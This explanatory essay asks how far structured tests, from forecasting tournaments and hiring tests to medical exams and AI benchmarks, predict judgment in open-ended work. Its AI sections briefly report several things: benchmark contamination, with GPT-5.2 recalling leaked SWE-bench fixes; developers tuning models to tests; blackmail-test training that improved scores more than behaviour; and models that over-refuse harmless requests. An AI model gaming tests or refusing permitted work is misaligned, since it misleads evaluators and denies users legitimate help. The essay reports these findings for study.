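There is good evidence that the skills measured by structured tests are not enough to solve ill-defined problems, though it is less clear that nobody can solve them without those skills. Even with a correlation of 0.43, the person with the lower intelligence score does better on the ill-defined problem in more than a third of pairs of people. Both the astronomy and the Lohhausen studies suggest that people also need to manage their own thinking.

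Correlations cannot establish that a structured skill is necessary for solving ill-defined problems. Suppose the skill is necessary, and half of those who have it succeed at some ill-defined problem. If 50 people out of 100 have the skill, 25 succeed, and the correlation between having the skill and succeeding is 0.58. If 98 out of 100 have it, 49 succeed, and the correlation is only 0.14. University students are closer to the second group, because they have already passed many exams. A study of students can therefore find a weak correlation even when the skill is necessary.

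A high correlation would not prove that a skill is necessary either, since a skill that merely helps can also produce one. Researchers would have to look for people who fail the structured test but still succeed at the ill-defined problem. The Tailorshop results suggest that some exist. Reasoning helped the Berlin students mainly through what they knew about economics and the factory, and this knowledge predicted success better than reasoning did, so someone who reasons a little less well but knows the business may do just as well.

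Small samples also leave the size of a correlation uncertain. With 137 students, an observed correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.18 to 0.48. Pooling studies narrows this range, but it doesn't add the kinds of people they left out. In 2017, Funke and colleagues found only three published studies that had given small-system tests to working people, and none that had tested managers, political advisers or scientists. A student who encounters a shirt factory for the first time has had no chance to develop the kind of recognition that Klein found in fire commanders, so these studies provide little evidence about whether test scores still matter among people with years of practice.

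Success in a simulation is also only a proxy for judgment at work. Company executives spend more than 80 percent of their time talking to people, as Süß and Kretzschmar point out, but the Tailorshop simulation doesn't include conversation.

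## Do people's test scores predict their judgment at work and in forecasting?

Forecasting lets researchers score people's judgments about real events instead of simulated ones. Someone who estimates a 70 percent chance that a president will be out of office by June has to decide which facts matter and how much, as in most open-ended work. Researchers can then check the estimate against what happened. Forecasting is still more structured than most work, because someone else chooses the question and decides how the answer will be judged.

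### Can anyone forecast politics?

In the late 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for probabilities instead of opinions. The project behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covered 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). The experts typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience, but Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, reports that they were barely more accurate than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance. They beat a group of undergraduates but were no more accurate in their own field than outside it. In a second summary, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins adds that a simple rule that recent trends would continue beat the experts, and that better statistical models beat them easily.

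Expertise helps on some subjects, even over decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They used the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A 70 percent forecast of an event that then happens scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 when predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, while other forecasters averaged 0.057. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters at predicting border changes and secessions, averaging 0.097 against 0.092. Tetlock and colleagues also complain that reviewers exaggerated Tetlock's 2005 results, which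 never showed that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

The long-range evidence is limited because only three countries changed their nuclear status and few of the forecasters were proliferation specialists (4 of 13 in 1988 and 11 of 34 in 1997). Still, the specialists' lead over generalists was larger for forecasts further into the future. When one country became a declared nuclear power within 25 years and another did not, specialists gave the first a higher probability about 97 percent of the time and generalists 89 percent, according to the figures in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. The paper attributes such high scores partly to easy questions.

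Tetlock's original data also contain signs of lasting skill. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists correlations from his book. Experts who were well calibrated on short-term questions tended to be well calibrated on long-term ones (0.53), and those well calibrated in their specialty tended to be so outside it (0.39). If accuracy were only luck, these correlations would be close to zero. The better experts differed in their style of thinking. Tetlock's "foxes", who combine many small ideas, were better calibrated than his "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Experts in greater demand as commentators and consultants were more overconfident.

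### What a forecasting tournament found

In 2011, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a contest between university teams to produce the most accurate forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people who took part for two years. IARPA wrote the 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before April 2012. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could change their estimates as often as they liked.

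Before the contest, everyone spent about two hours taking psychological tests and tests of political knowledge. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. The table shows how each measure correlated with forecasting error, so a negative number means that people with higher values on that measure tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with error |
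|---|---|
| Pattern-reasoning test | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge | −0.22 |
| Open-minded thinking (questionnaire) | −0.10 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | −0.49 |

Reliability was 0.71 for the reasoning test and 0.88 for the accuracy scores, so correcting for unreliability raises the size of that correlation only to about 0.29. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together accounted for about 10 percent of the differences in accuracy. Two work habits, thinking for longer and forecasting more often, accounted for 29 percent of those differences.

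The researchers assigned teams and training at random, so those correlations probably reflect real effects. The correlations with work habits are harder to interpret. People who update often can use later news, and when Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast on a question, frequent updaters no longer had an advantage, though the other correlations remained.

The reasoning test also predicted accuracy less well as the tournament went on. Its correlation with error was −0.22 on the first 50 questions and −0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice made up for some differences in ability. Early accuracy remained predictive for longer. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had each attempted about 15 of them. On the remaining questions, the two groups differed in accuracy by more than half a standard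 deviation on average.

These results count strongly against the claim that political events are too unpredictable for skill to matter. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2, the forecasters averaged 0.30, while giving every answer an equal chance would have scored 0.53. Politics has many of the features that Shanteau associated with poor expert judgment, including long delays before feedback. But the tournament provided many clear questions and a score for each one, which political experts usually lack.

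The tournament covered events months away, and the people who forecast those well may not be the ones to trust about the distant future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including risks up to 2100. Some were experts in the relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 of 172 questions. The two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or a continuation of trends. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given only a 2.3 percent chance of that happening by then.

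People who were more accurate on those 38 questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks, so we cannot use their accuracy to decide between the optimists and the pessimists. The more accurate forecasters may still turn out to be better at long-range forecasting too.

### When a track record beats a test

In the first season of a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 326 volunteers forecast some or all of 188 events. Personal characteristics, including test scores and education, accounted for about 14 percent of the differences in their accuracy. Once 20 questions had closed, past performance predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. After 80 questions, past performance and personal characteristics together accounted for 57 percent of the differences.

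At first, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made was the best predictor in their record. Past accuracy became a better predictor only after about 40 questions. In the second season, 547 paid workers had to make a minimum number of forecasts each week, so they differed less in effort, and past accuracy was the best predictor in their record from the start.

Test scores can predict forecasting accuracy much better than they did in Mellers and colleagues' tournament if the forecasting task is more like the tests. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,194 people a battery of tests with 20 scores and asked them to predict 36 quantities that change over time. Combined test scores correlated with forecasting error at about −0.67. Predicting the next value in a series is more like a reasoning test than following a political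 crisis for months is, and a large battery is more reliable than a single test. Mellers and colleagues had also admitted only people with a degree, who scored far above average on reasoning, so there were fewer weak reasoners for a test to identify. Merkle and colleagues found that most of their tests measured low ability more precisely than high ability.

The best short test of forecasting skill includes some forecasting. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that combines real forecasting questions with reasoning tasks and accounts for 75 percent of the differences in people's forecasting accuracy. An article with the same title in the newsletter Telling the Future reports that the reasoning tasks alone accounted for about 40 percent in an earlier version. A third of superforecasters scored outside the top quarter on the newer test, so an employer who used it to find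 the very best forecasters would miss many of them.

### Hiring and range restriction

Most employers can't watch an applicant make 80 forecasts, so they rely on tests and interviews. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998) summarised decades of research on how well these methods predict job performance. Their estimates guided the field until Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that most were considerably too high.

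| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Much of the disagreement concerns range restriction. Researchers can measure job performance only among people who got the job, and if the firm hired them for their high test scores, those scores will be close together. Suppose scores correlate 0.5 with performance among all applicants. If the firm hires the top-scoring half, the standard deviation of scores falls by about 40 percent, and the correlation among the people hired is 0.33. If it hires the top 10 percent, the correlation is 0.23.

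Researchers can work backwards from r, the correlation among employees, to R, the correlation among all applicants:

R = r·U / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. In the first example, U is 1.66, and the formula turns 0.33 back into 0.5.

The correction can be too large if it assumes that the firm
used the test to choose people when it didn't. In many studies, researchers test people who already have the job. Suppose the firm hired the better half of its applicants by interview, and interview ratings correlate 0.3 with the test. The employees' test scores will be only about 3 percent less spread out than the applicants', so U is 1.03 and a correlation of 0.33 needs almost no correction. A researcher who used the value of 1.66 from a firm that selected on the test would wrongly report 0.5. Sackett and colleagues argued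 that earlier reviews had made this kind of mistake, and recommended not correcting such studies without good evidence about U.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute that advice. A firm may have chosen its staff using school results and several interviews, then lost the weakest of them, which could narrow the range of ability far more than one interview would. Other critics object that the new estimates for ability tests don't account for differences in job complexity. Sackett and colleagues are right that a borrowed U is weak evidence about a firm that selected people differently. But wherever selection did narrow the range, leaving out the correction will make the estimate too low, and nobody can tell by how much without applicants' scores.

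The dispute matters less for judging one person than it appears from the table. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the person in a pair with the higher ability score is the better worker about 67 percent of the time when the correlation is 0.51, and about 60 percent when it is 0.31.

On the revised figures, structured interviews may be the best predictor of job performance, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* from SIOP, the professional society for psychologists who study work. Interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and mark the answers on a fixed scale, but the questions are often about messy situations, such as what to do when two important clients need help at once. This suggests that an employer can mark answers consistently while keeping part of the task open-ended. However, performance in these studies usually means a supervisor's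 rating, and someone who impresses interviewers may impress supervisors for the same reasons, whether or not they have good judgment.

### Do licensing exams predict good practice?

Patient mortality is a measure of doctors' performance that depends less on anyone's opinion. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) examined about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. Each extra point a doctor had scored on a licensing exam in clinical knowledge was associated with about 0.2 percent lower patient mortality.

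*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States. It compares how well certification exam scores and ratings by supervisors who had watched the doctors work predicted patient deaths. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam were 8 percent less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. If 3.5 percent of patients die within a week, that means about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000. Supervisors' overall ratings of the same doctors during training did not reliably predict deaths. Better doctors may get jobs in better hospitals, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this, but that would not easily explain why exam scores predicted deaths better than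 the ratings did.

Written exams still miss part of a doctor's work. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities*, studied Canadian doctors who had taken an exam with actors playing patients. Doctors who communicated poorly with the actors later received more complaints, even after the researchers accounted for written scores. In an exam like this, an actor could play the woman with the upset stomach, and examiners could see which doctors ask about her jaw.

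The evidence on lawyers is weaker. *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2023) compared Nevada lawyers' bar exam scores with ratings of their effectiveness by supervisors, peers and judges, and found only a weak relationship. But the study could not include people who failed the exam and never practised, and colleagues may disagree about what makes a lawyer effective. Both problems would weaken the correlation even if the exam measured something every lawyer needs. Legal work has no outcome as easy to count as deaths in hospital, so it is hard to tell whether the correlation is weak because of the exam or because of the ratings.

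### What people can do and what they usually do

Exam candidates know someone is assessing them, try as hard as they can, and have to sustain that effort for only a few hours. Psychologists call this maximum performance, as opposed to typical performance, which is how people work on an ordinary day.

In *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance*, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) compared the maximum and typical speeds of 1,370 supermarket cashiers. To measure maximum speed, they timed the cashiers on a standard set of groceries and asked them to work as fast as they could without making mistakes. The stores' electronic checkouts recorded typical speed over ordinary shifts. Although the task was almost the same, the two speeds correlated at only 0.14 among new cashiers and 0.32 among experienced ones, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest at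 work.

The gap could be wider in open-ended work, where nobody tells people when they have done enough. A doctor who would ask about jaw pain in an exam might not ask at the end of a night shift, when the caller seems sure that she has eaten bad fish. Typical behaviour also mattered more in the tournament than it does on a test, because forecasters decided for themselves, over many months, whether to revisit a question. This may be one reason their work habits predicted accuracy better than their test scores did.

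### What intelligence tests leave out

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West argue that intelligence tests also don't measure much of what makes thinking rational. In an experiment they published in 2008, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of the other car in a crash. About 78 percent thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same facts about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. Students with high scores on the SAT, a college admission test, were about as biased as the rest.

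A typical test question gives people no reason to prefer one answer, so it cannot show whether they would judge evidence fairly when they do have a preference. That tendency is hard to measure. In Mellers and colleagues' forecasting tournament, a questionnaire on open-minded thinking asked people to describe their own thinking, and their scores had a correlation of only −0.10 with forecasting error. The correlation may be weak because the forecasters' scores, which averaged 5.9 out of 7, varied too little to reveal a stronger link, or because people are poor judges of their own open-mindedness.

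Stanovich and West later helped develop a broad test of rational thinking. Reviewing it in 2017, the psychologist Stuart Ritchie objected that its scores correlated at about 0.7 with intelligence, so he doubted that it measured something very different from intelligence. But a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and some of the remainder seems to matter for forecasting. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating probabilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

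Ritchie's objection is stronger for rational thinking as a whole than for the bias in the car experiment, where ability made little difference. An employer who wants to know whether a clever analyst will take opposing evidence seriously would learn little from another reasoning test. The employer would learn more by giving the analyst evidence against a view they already hold.

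## What do AI benchmark scores measure, and how far do they generalise?

Patients of doctors who did well on their certification exam were less likely to die, which suggests that the exam measures something useful on the ward. AI models can pass professional exams too. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a 2023 Forbes article reporting that OpenAI's GPT-4 outscored 90 percent of lawyers taking the bar exam. But the link between exam scores and performance among doctors may not hold for AI models.

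### What a professional exam stands in for

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that professional exams overemphasise what language models are good at. "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day," they wrote (quoted in Roig, 2025, *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*). Human lawyers don't do that either, and people still use the bar exam to screen them, so the objection is incomplete without a reason why a pass should mean less when a model gets it.

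A person who passes an exam has usually also acquired skills it doesn't test. A medical exam can leave out most of what doctors do because candidates also get years of supervised practice, and because people who can do the hard parts can nearly always do the easy ones. If a candidate can interpret an electrocardiogram, the examiner doesn't need to check that she can remember what a patient told her five minutes ago. A model may have learned the same material from text alone, so its pass is weaker evidence of skills the exam leaves out.

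Models can also combine abilities in ways that are unusual in people. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, estimated the abilities of 15 models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that work through problems step by step were better at logic and mathematics. Small models that had learned to reason from a larger one could therefore be good at logic but know relatively little.

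Exam writers choose questions that show differences in ability between people, and those questions may not test the abilities that differ between models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A student who solves an AIME problem could also solve it with awkward numbers, given more time, but language models struggled with large numbers, so their AIME scores would not have predicted how well they handled them. A model that can run code no longer has this weakness, but it may have others that no exam writer thought to test.

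By the same argument, a model could be better than its exam scores suggest, since one model may know every medical specialty. Researchers have to compare models with one another to find out how informative a model's score is.

### Is there a general factor in benchmark scores?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests share a general factor. If models have one too, a high score on even a narrow exam would be a sign of high ability elsewhere. Earlier research supports this view. A study of 591 models, cited in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), found an average correlation of 0.73 between scores on 12 tests.

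Researchers use factor analysis to infer such factors from the correlations between benchmark scores. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark depends partly on one hidden ability and partly on things specific to that benchmark. If the hidden ability correlates 0.9 with one benchmark and 0.8 with another, those two benchmarks should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Two benchmarks of office work that each correlate 0.7 with the hidden ability should correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If they correlate at 0.8 instead, one ability can't explain the pattern, so researchers add a second factor, which they might interpret as skill at office work.

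Zhu applied this method to a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The data covered 421 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work or long tasks with tools. The main results come only from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12.

The correlations between benchmarks averaged 0.79. One factor captured as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks, while the next captured less than one benchmark's worth, which is less than random numbers would usually produce. The data therefore supported only one factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance, and the benchmarks of paid work did not form a separate factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation the benchmarks shared.

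Zhu also tried to predict scores on each benchmark of paid work from scores on the other 11 benchmarks. The average of the other scores accounted for 77 percent of the differences between configurations, and using three factors raised this to 81 percent. The three factors did better than the average only with linear formulas, and did worse with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. The 11 benchmarks included the other three benchmarks of paid work, so Zhu did not test whether academic benchmarks alone could predict paid work.

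### Why the general factor may promise too much

Much of the general factor may reflect release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Newer models tend to be better at almost everything because developers improve the data and training methods and build larger models at the same time. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary among children of all ages because both increase with age, but it predicts very little among ten-year-olds.

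A buyer usually chooses between models released at about the same time. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 and that release date accounts for half of the variation in each. Among models of the same age, the correlation would be (0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.58. If scores follow bell curves, the two benchmarks would rank 70 percent of same-age pairs in the same order, compared with 79 percent of pairs drawn from all the models.

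When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. In an earlier study that Zhu describes, removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. A general factor probably remains among models of similar age and size, but it is weaker than the unadjusted figures suggest.

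A more serious limit is that every score in the study, including the scores for paid work, comes from a benchmark, so the study has no outside criterion. The results show that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, just as people who do well on intelligence tests tend to do well on tests built from tiny artificial systems. If all 12 benchmarks supply the relevant facts, even a perfect correlation between them would not show which model would ask for facts it hadn't been given, as it would need to do by asking the woman on the phone about her jaw.

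### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Bean and colleagues, a team that included 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and the reviewers counted even an argument that the tasks were realistic as evidence. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

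Only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without these, readers can mistake luck for skill. If a model solves 75 percent of 500 tasks, its success rate on similar tasks could be 4 points higher or lower. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) concludes that when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) rank close together on a leaderboard, their ranks often do not show which agent is better.

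A benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid. One way to check is to compare it with other benchmarks meant to measure the same thing and see whether they agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks under labels such as reasoning, knowledge and bias. They then dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or the answer format had distorted the results.

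Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, refusing harmful requests or detecting unsafe content, often ranked the models quite differently. Correlations between them were often weak, and some were negative. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, as one would expect if a general factor drives scores on both.

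BBQ, a test of bias, shows how a benchmark can measure something other than what its name suggests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

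Benchmarks with the same scoring format also tended to agree, and in the main analysis format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as subject did. Agreement was especially strong among benchmarks on which an AI judge graded free text. This complicates measuring open-ended judgment, because free text usually needs a judge, and two such benchmarks could agree because their judges give higher scores to the same style of answer.

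Safety may have several separate parts, and a good test of one need not agree with a good test of another. For example, models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, so a test that rewards refusing harmful requests and a test that rewards answering harmless ones rank models in nearly opposite orders. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, but a buyer who sees one score labelled "safety" can't tell which part it covers.

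### Can ratings of a task predict who will solve it?

Zhou and colleagues want to replace labels and averages with a description of what each question demands. Their method, ADeLe, rates a question on 18 scales from 0 to 5 or more. Most of the scales cover abilities or kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or natural science, and one measures how unusual the question is. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, some from law school admission tests and civil service exams.

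A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

To make their predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a program on the ratings and on each model's record of right and wrong answers. The table shows how well the program separated questions a model would get right from questions it would get wrong. Each figure is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

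| Model | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average of 15 models, weighted by their accuracy | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

A model's average score can't distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong, so ADeLe is an advance. On new benchmarks, ADeLe also beat the 0.69 scored by a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

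ADeLe helps explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft's summary of the research, the same model can score above 90 percent on an easy reasoning test and below 15 percent on a demanding one.

The summary also says that ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's 0.88 from the table, which is for familiar benchmarks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. Even a true accuracy of 88 percent would be less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI's o1 answered 84 percent of all the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been 84 percent accurate.

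The predictions became less reliable on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models such as o1, and the 2025 study tested no newer models. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this decline to a shortage of very hard questions. They also had few questions that require social understanding or test how a model acts over a long interaction.

Another difficulty with open-ended work is that someone has to rate a task's demands before anyone fully understands the task. A rater who read only the woman's question about a stomach remedy would probably rate it as easy. ADeLe has scales for identifying relevant information and for recognising what one does not know, and the adviser needs both skills. But a rater would score the question highly on those scales only if they suspected that the woman had left something out.

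### Leaked answers and tuning to the test

A model can also do well on a benchmark because it has seen the answers. Roig describes an experiment in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that a website had published before September 5, 2021, but could not solve any easy problems published after that date. Current models are far more capable, but leaked answers can still distort their scores.

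The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time a standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

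OpenAI had software engineers examine 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features the description didn't mention. If those 82 problems were impossible to solve from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score no more than 84 percent. The best model at the time scored 80.9 percent.

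Some of the answers had also leaked into the models' training data. The original fixes are public, and all three models that OpenAI probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of the fixes or problem descriptions from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a setting that the problem description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

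The flawed tests made scores too low and the leaks made them too high, so it became hard to interpret further gains. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but did not estimate how many points this added. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now marks it as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The group had previously estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems contained errors, whereas OpenAI's audit implies at least 16 percent.

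Developers can also tune a model to a test without showing it the answers. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks. They also criticise OpenAI for funding FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which it then advertised its results. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders had no good way to check whether it kept that agreement, although the arrangement does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

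Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without meaning to cheat. A developer who tries 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score has selected partly for luck and partly for a good fit to that test. Similarly, training on dilemmas like those in Anthropic's blackmail test improved the test results much more than it improved behaviour elsewhere.

### Do public rankings hold up on hidden tasks?

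Hidden tasks guard against both problems and show how far a public ranking can be trusted. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that rankings based on public scores often fail this check. Their most striking evidence is a contest with 149 teams in which the correlation between public and hidden rankings was −0.13. If that figure applied to all 149 teams, it would be strong evidence that the public ranking did not predict the hidden one.

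The figure actually comes from 13 teams. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, explain that 149 teams registered for the contest, which was about maintaining industrial equipment, but that most never produced a working entry. The contest had two tracks:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
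| Correlation between public and hidden rankings | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |

With 13 teams, a correlation of −0.13 is compatible with a true value between about −0.64 and 0.45. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports this interval and calls the result only suggestive, but also counts it as partial support for its position.

The scores were also very coarse, because each phase had only 11 tasks. The public leader in the execution track fell from 72.7 to 45.5 percent, or from 8 tasks to 5. A team that would solve 60 percent of such tasks in the long run has a 30 percent chance of solving 8 or more out of 11 and a 25 percent chance of solving 5 or fewer. Much of the change in the ranking could therefore have been due to luck.

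Every team in the contest had to use the same AI model, Llama 3 70B, and competed on the instructions and code around it, so the results are little help in choosing between models. The hidden tasks also involved kinds of equipment that the public tasks did not, so a team could have fallen in rank because it had tuned its entry to the public tasks or because its methods did not suit the new equipment.

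The planning track provides better evidence. Its public ranking was a fairly good guide to the hidden one, but the average score fell by 11 points. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern across eight agent benchmarks, where researchers could predict agents' rankings more reliably than their scores. The best methods for choosing a subset of tasks put at least 90 percent of pairs of agents in the right order. A buyer may therefore be able to use a leaderboard to choose the better of two agents, but not to judge whether either is good enough.

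Hidden tasks are still benchmark tasks, and few studies compare benchmark scores with the judgments people make in real work. In one that does, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes.

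The maintainers covered only three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 problems, and experts can disagree about what makes code acceptable. Still, the result suggests that a model's score overstates how much of its work a project could use. Finding out whether models with higher scores also write more acceptable fixes would require maintainers to review the work of many models.

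## What happens to AI performance when a task is made less structured?

The maintainers in METR's study reviewed code that had already passed automatic tests, so only the standard for judging it changed. Comparisons like this are more informative than scores on unrelated benchmarks, which can differ for many reasons besides structure.

A model may score lower on the less structured version of a task for several reasons. It may lack an ability the structured version didn't require, such as choosing what to ask. It may never receive a fact it needs. The user may misunderstand or ignore good advice. Or the grader may require more. Only the first is clearly a failure of the model's judgment, although a good adviser would also ask for missing facts and check that the user had understood.

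### Removing the familiar answer

The smallest change of this kind alters one answer option and leaves the medical question intact. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in 68 multiple-choice exam questions with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was now the right choice. In tests run in spring 2025, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93 to 84 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 81 to 43 percent. The two models built to reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, lost the least accuracy.

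Bedi and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on familiar answer patterns. But the altered questions are also harder, because a candidate can pick a familiar answer without ruling out the others but has to rule out every other option to be sure of "none". No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen. Even so, the models clearly did better when the right answer was listed, and people who ask for advice don't supply such a list.

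### Asking for the facts

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) tested whether a model could find the facts it needed for a diagnosis. The main experiment used 181 cases that the model had diagnosed correctly from the complete file. The model now saw only the patient's initial complaint and had to request further facts one at a time. It diagnosed 33.1 percent of the cases correctly after three requests and 52.5 percent after twelve.

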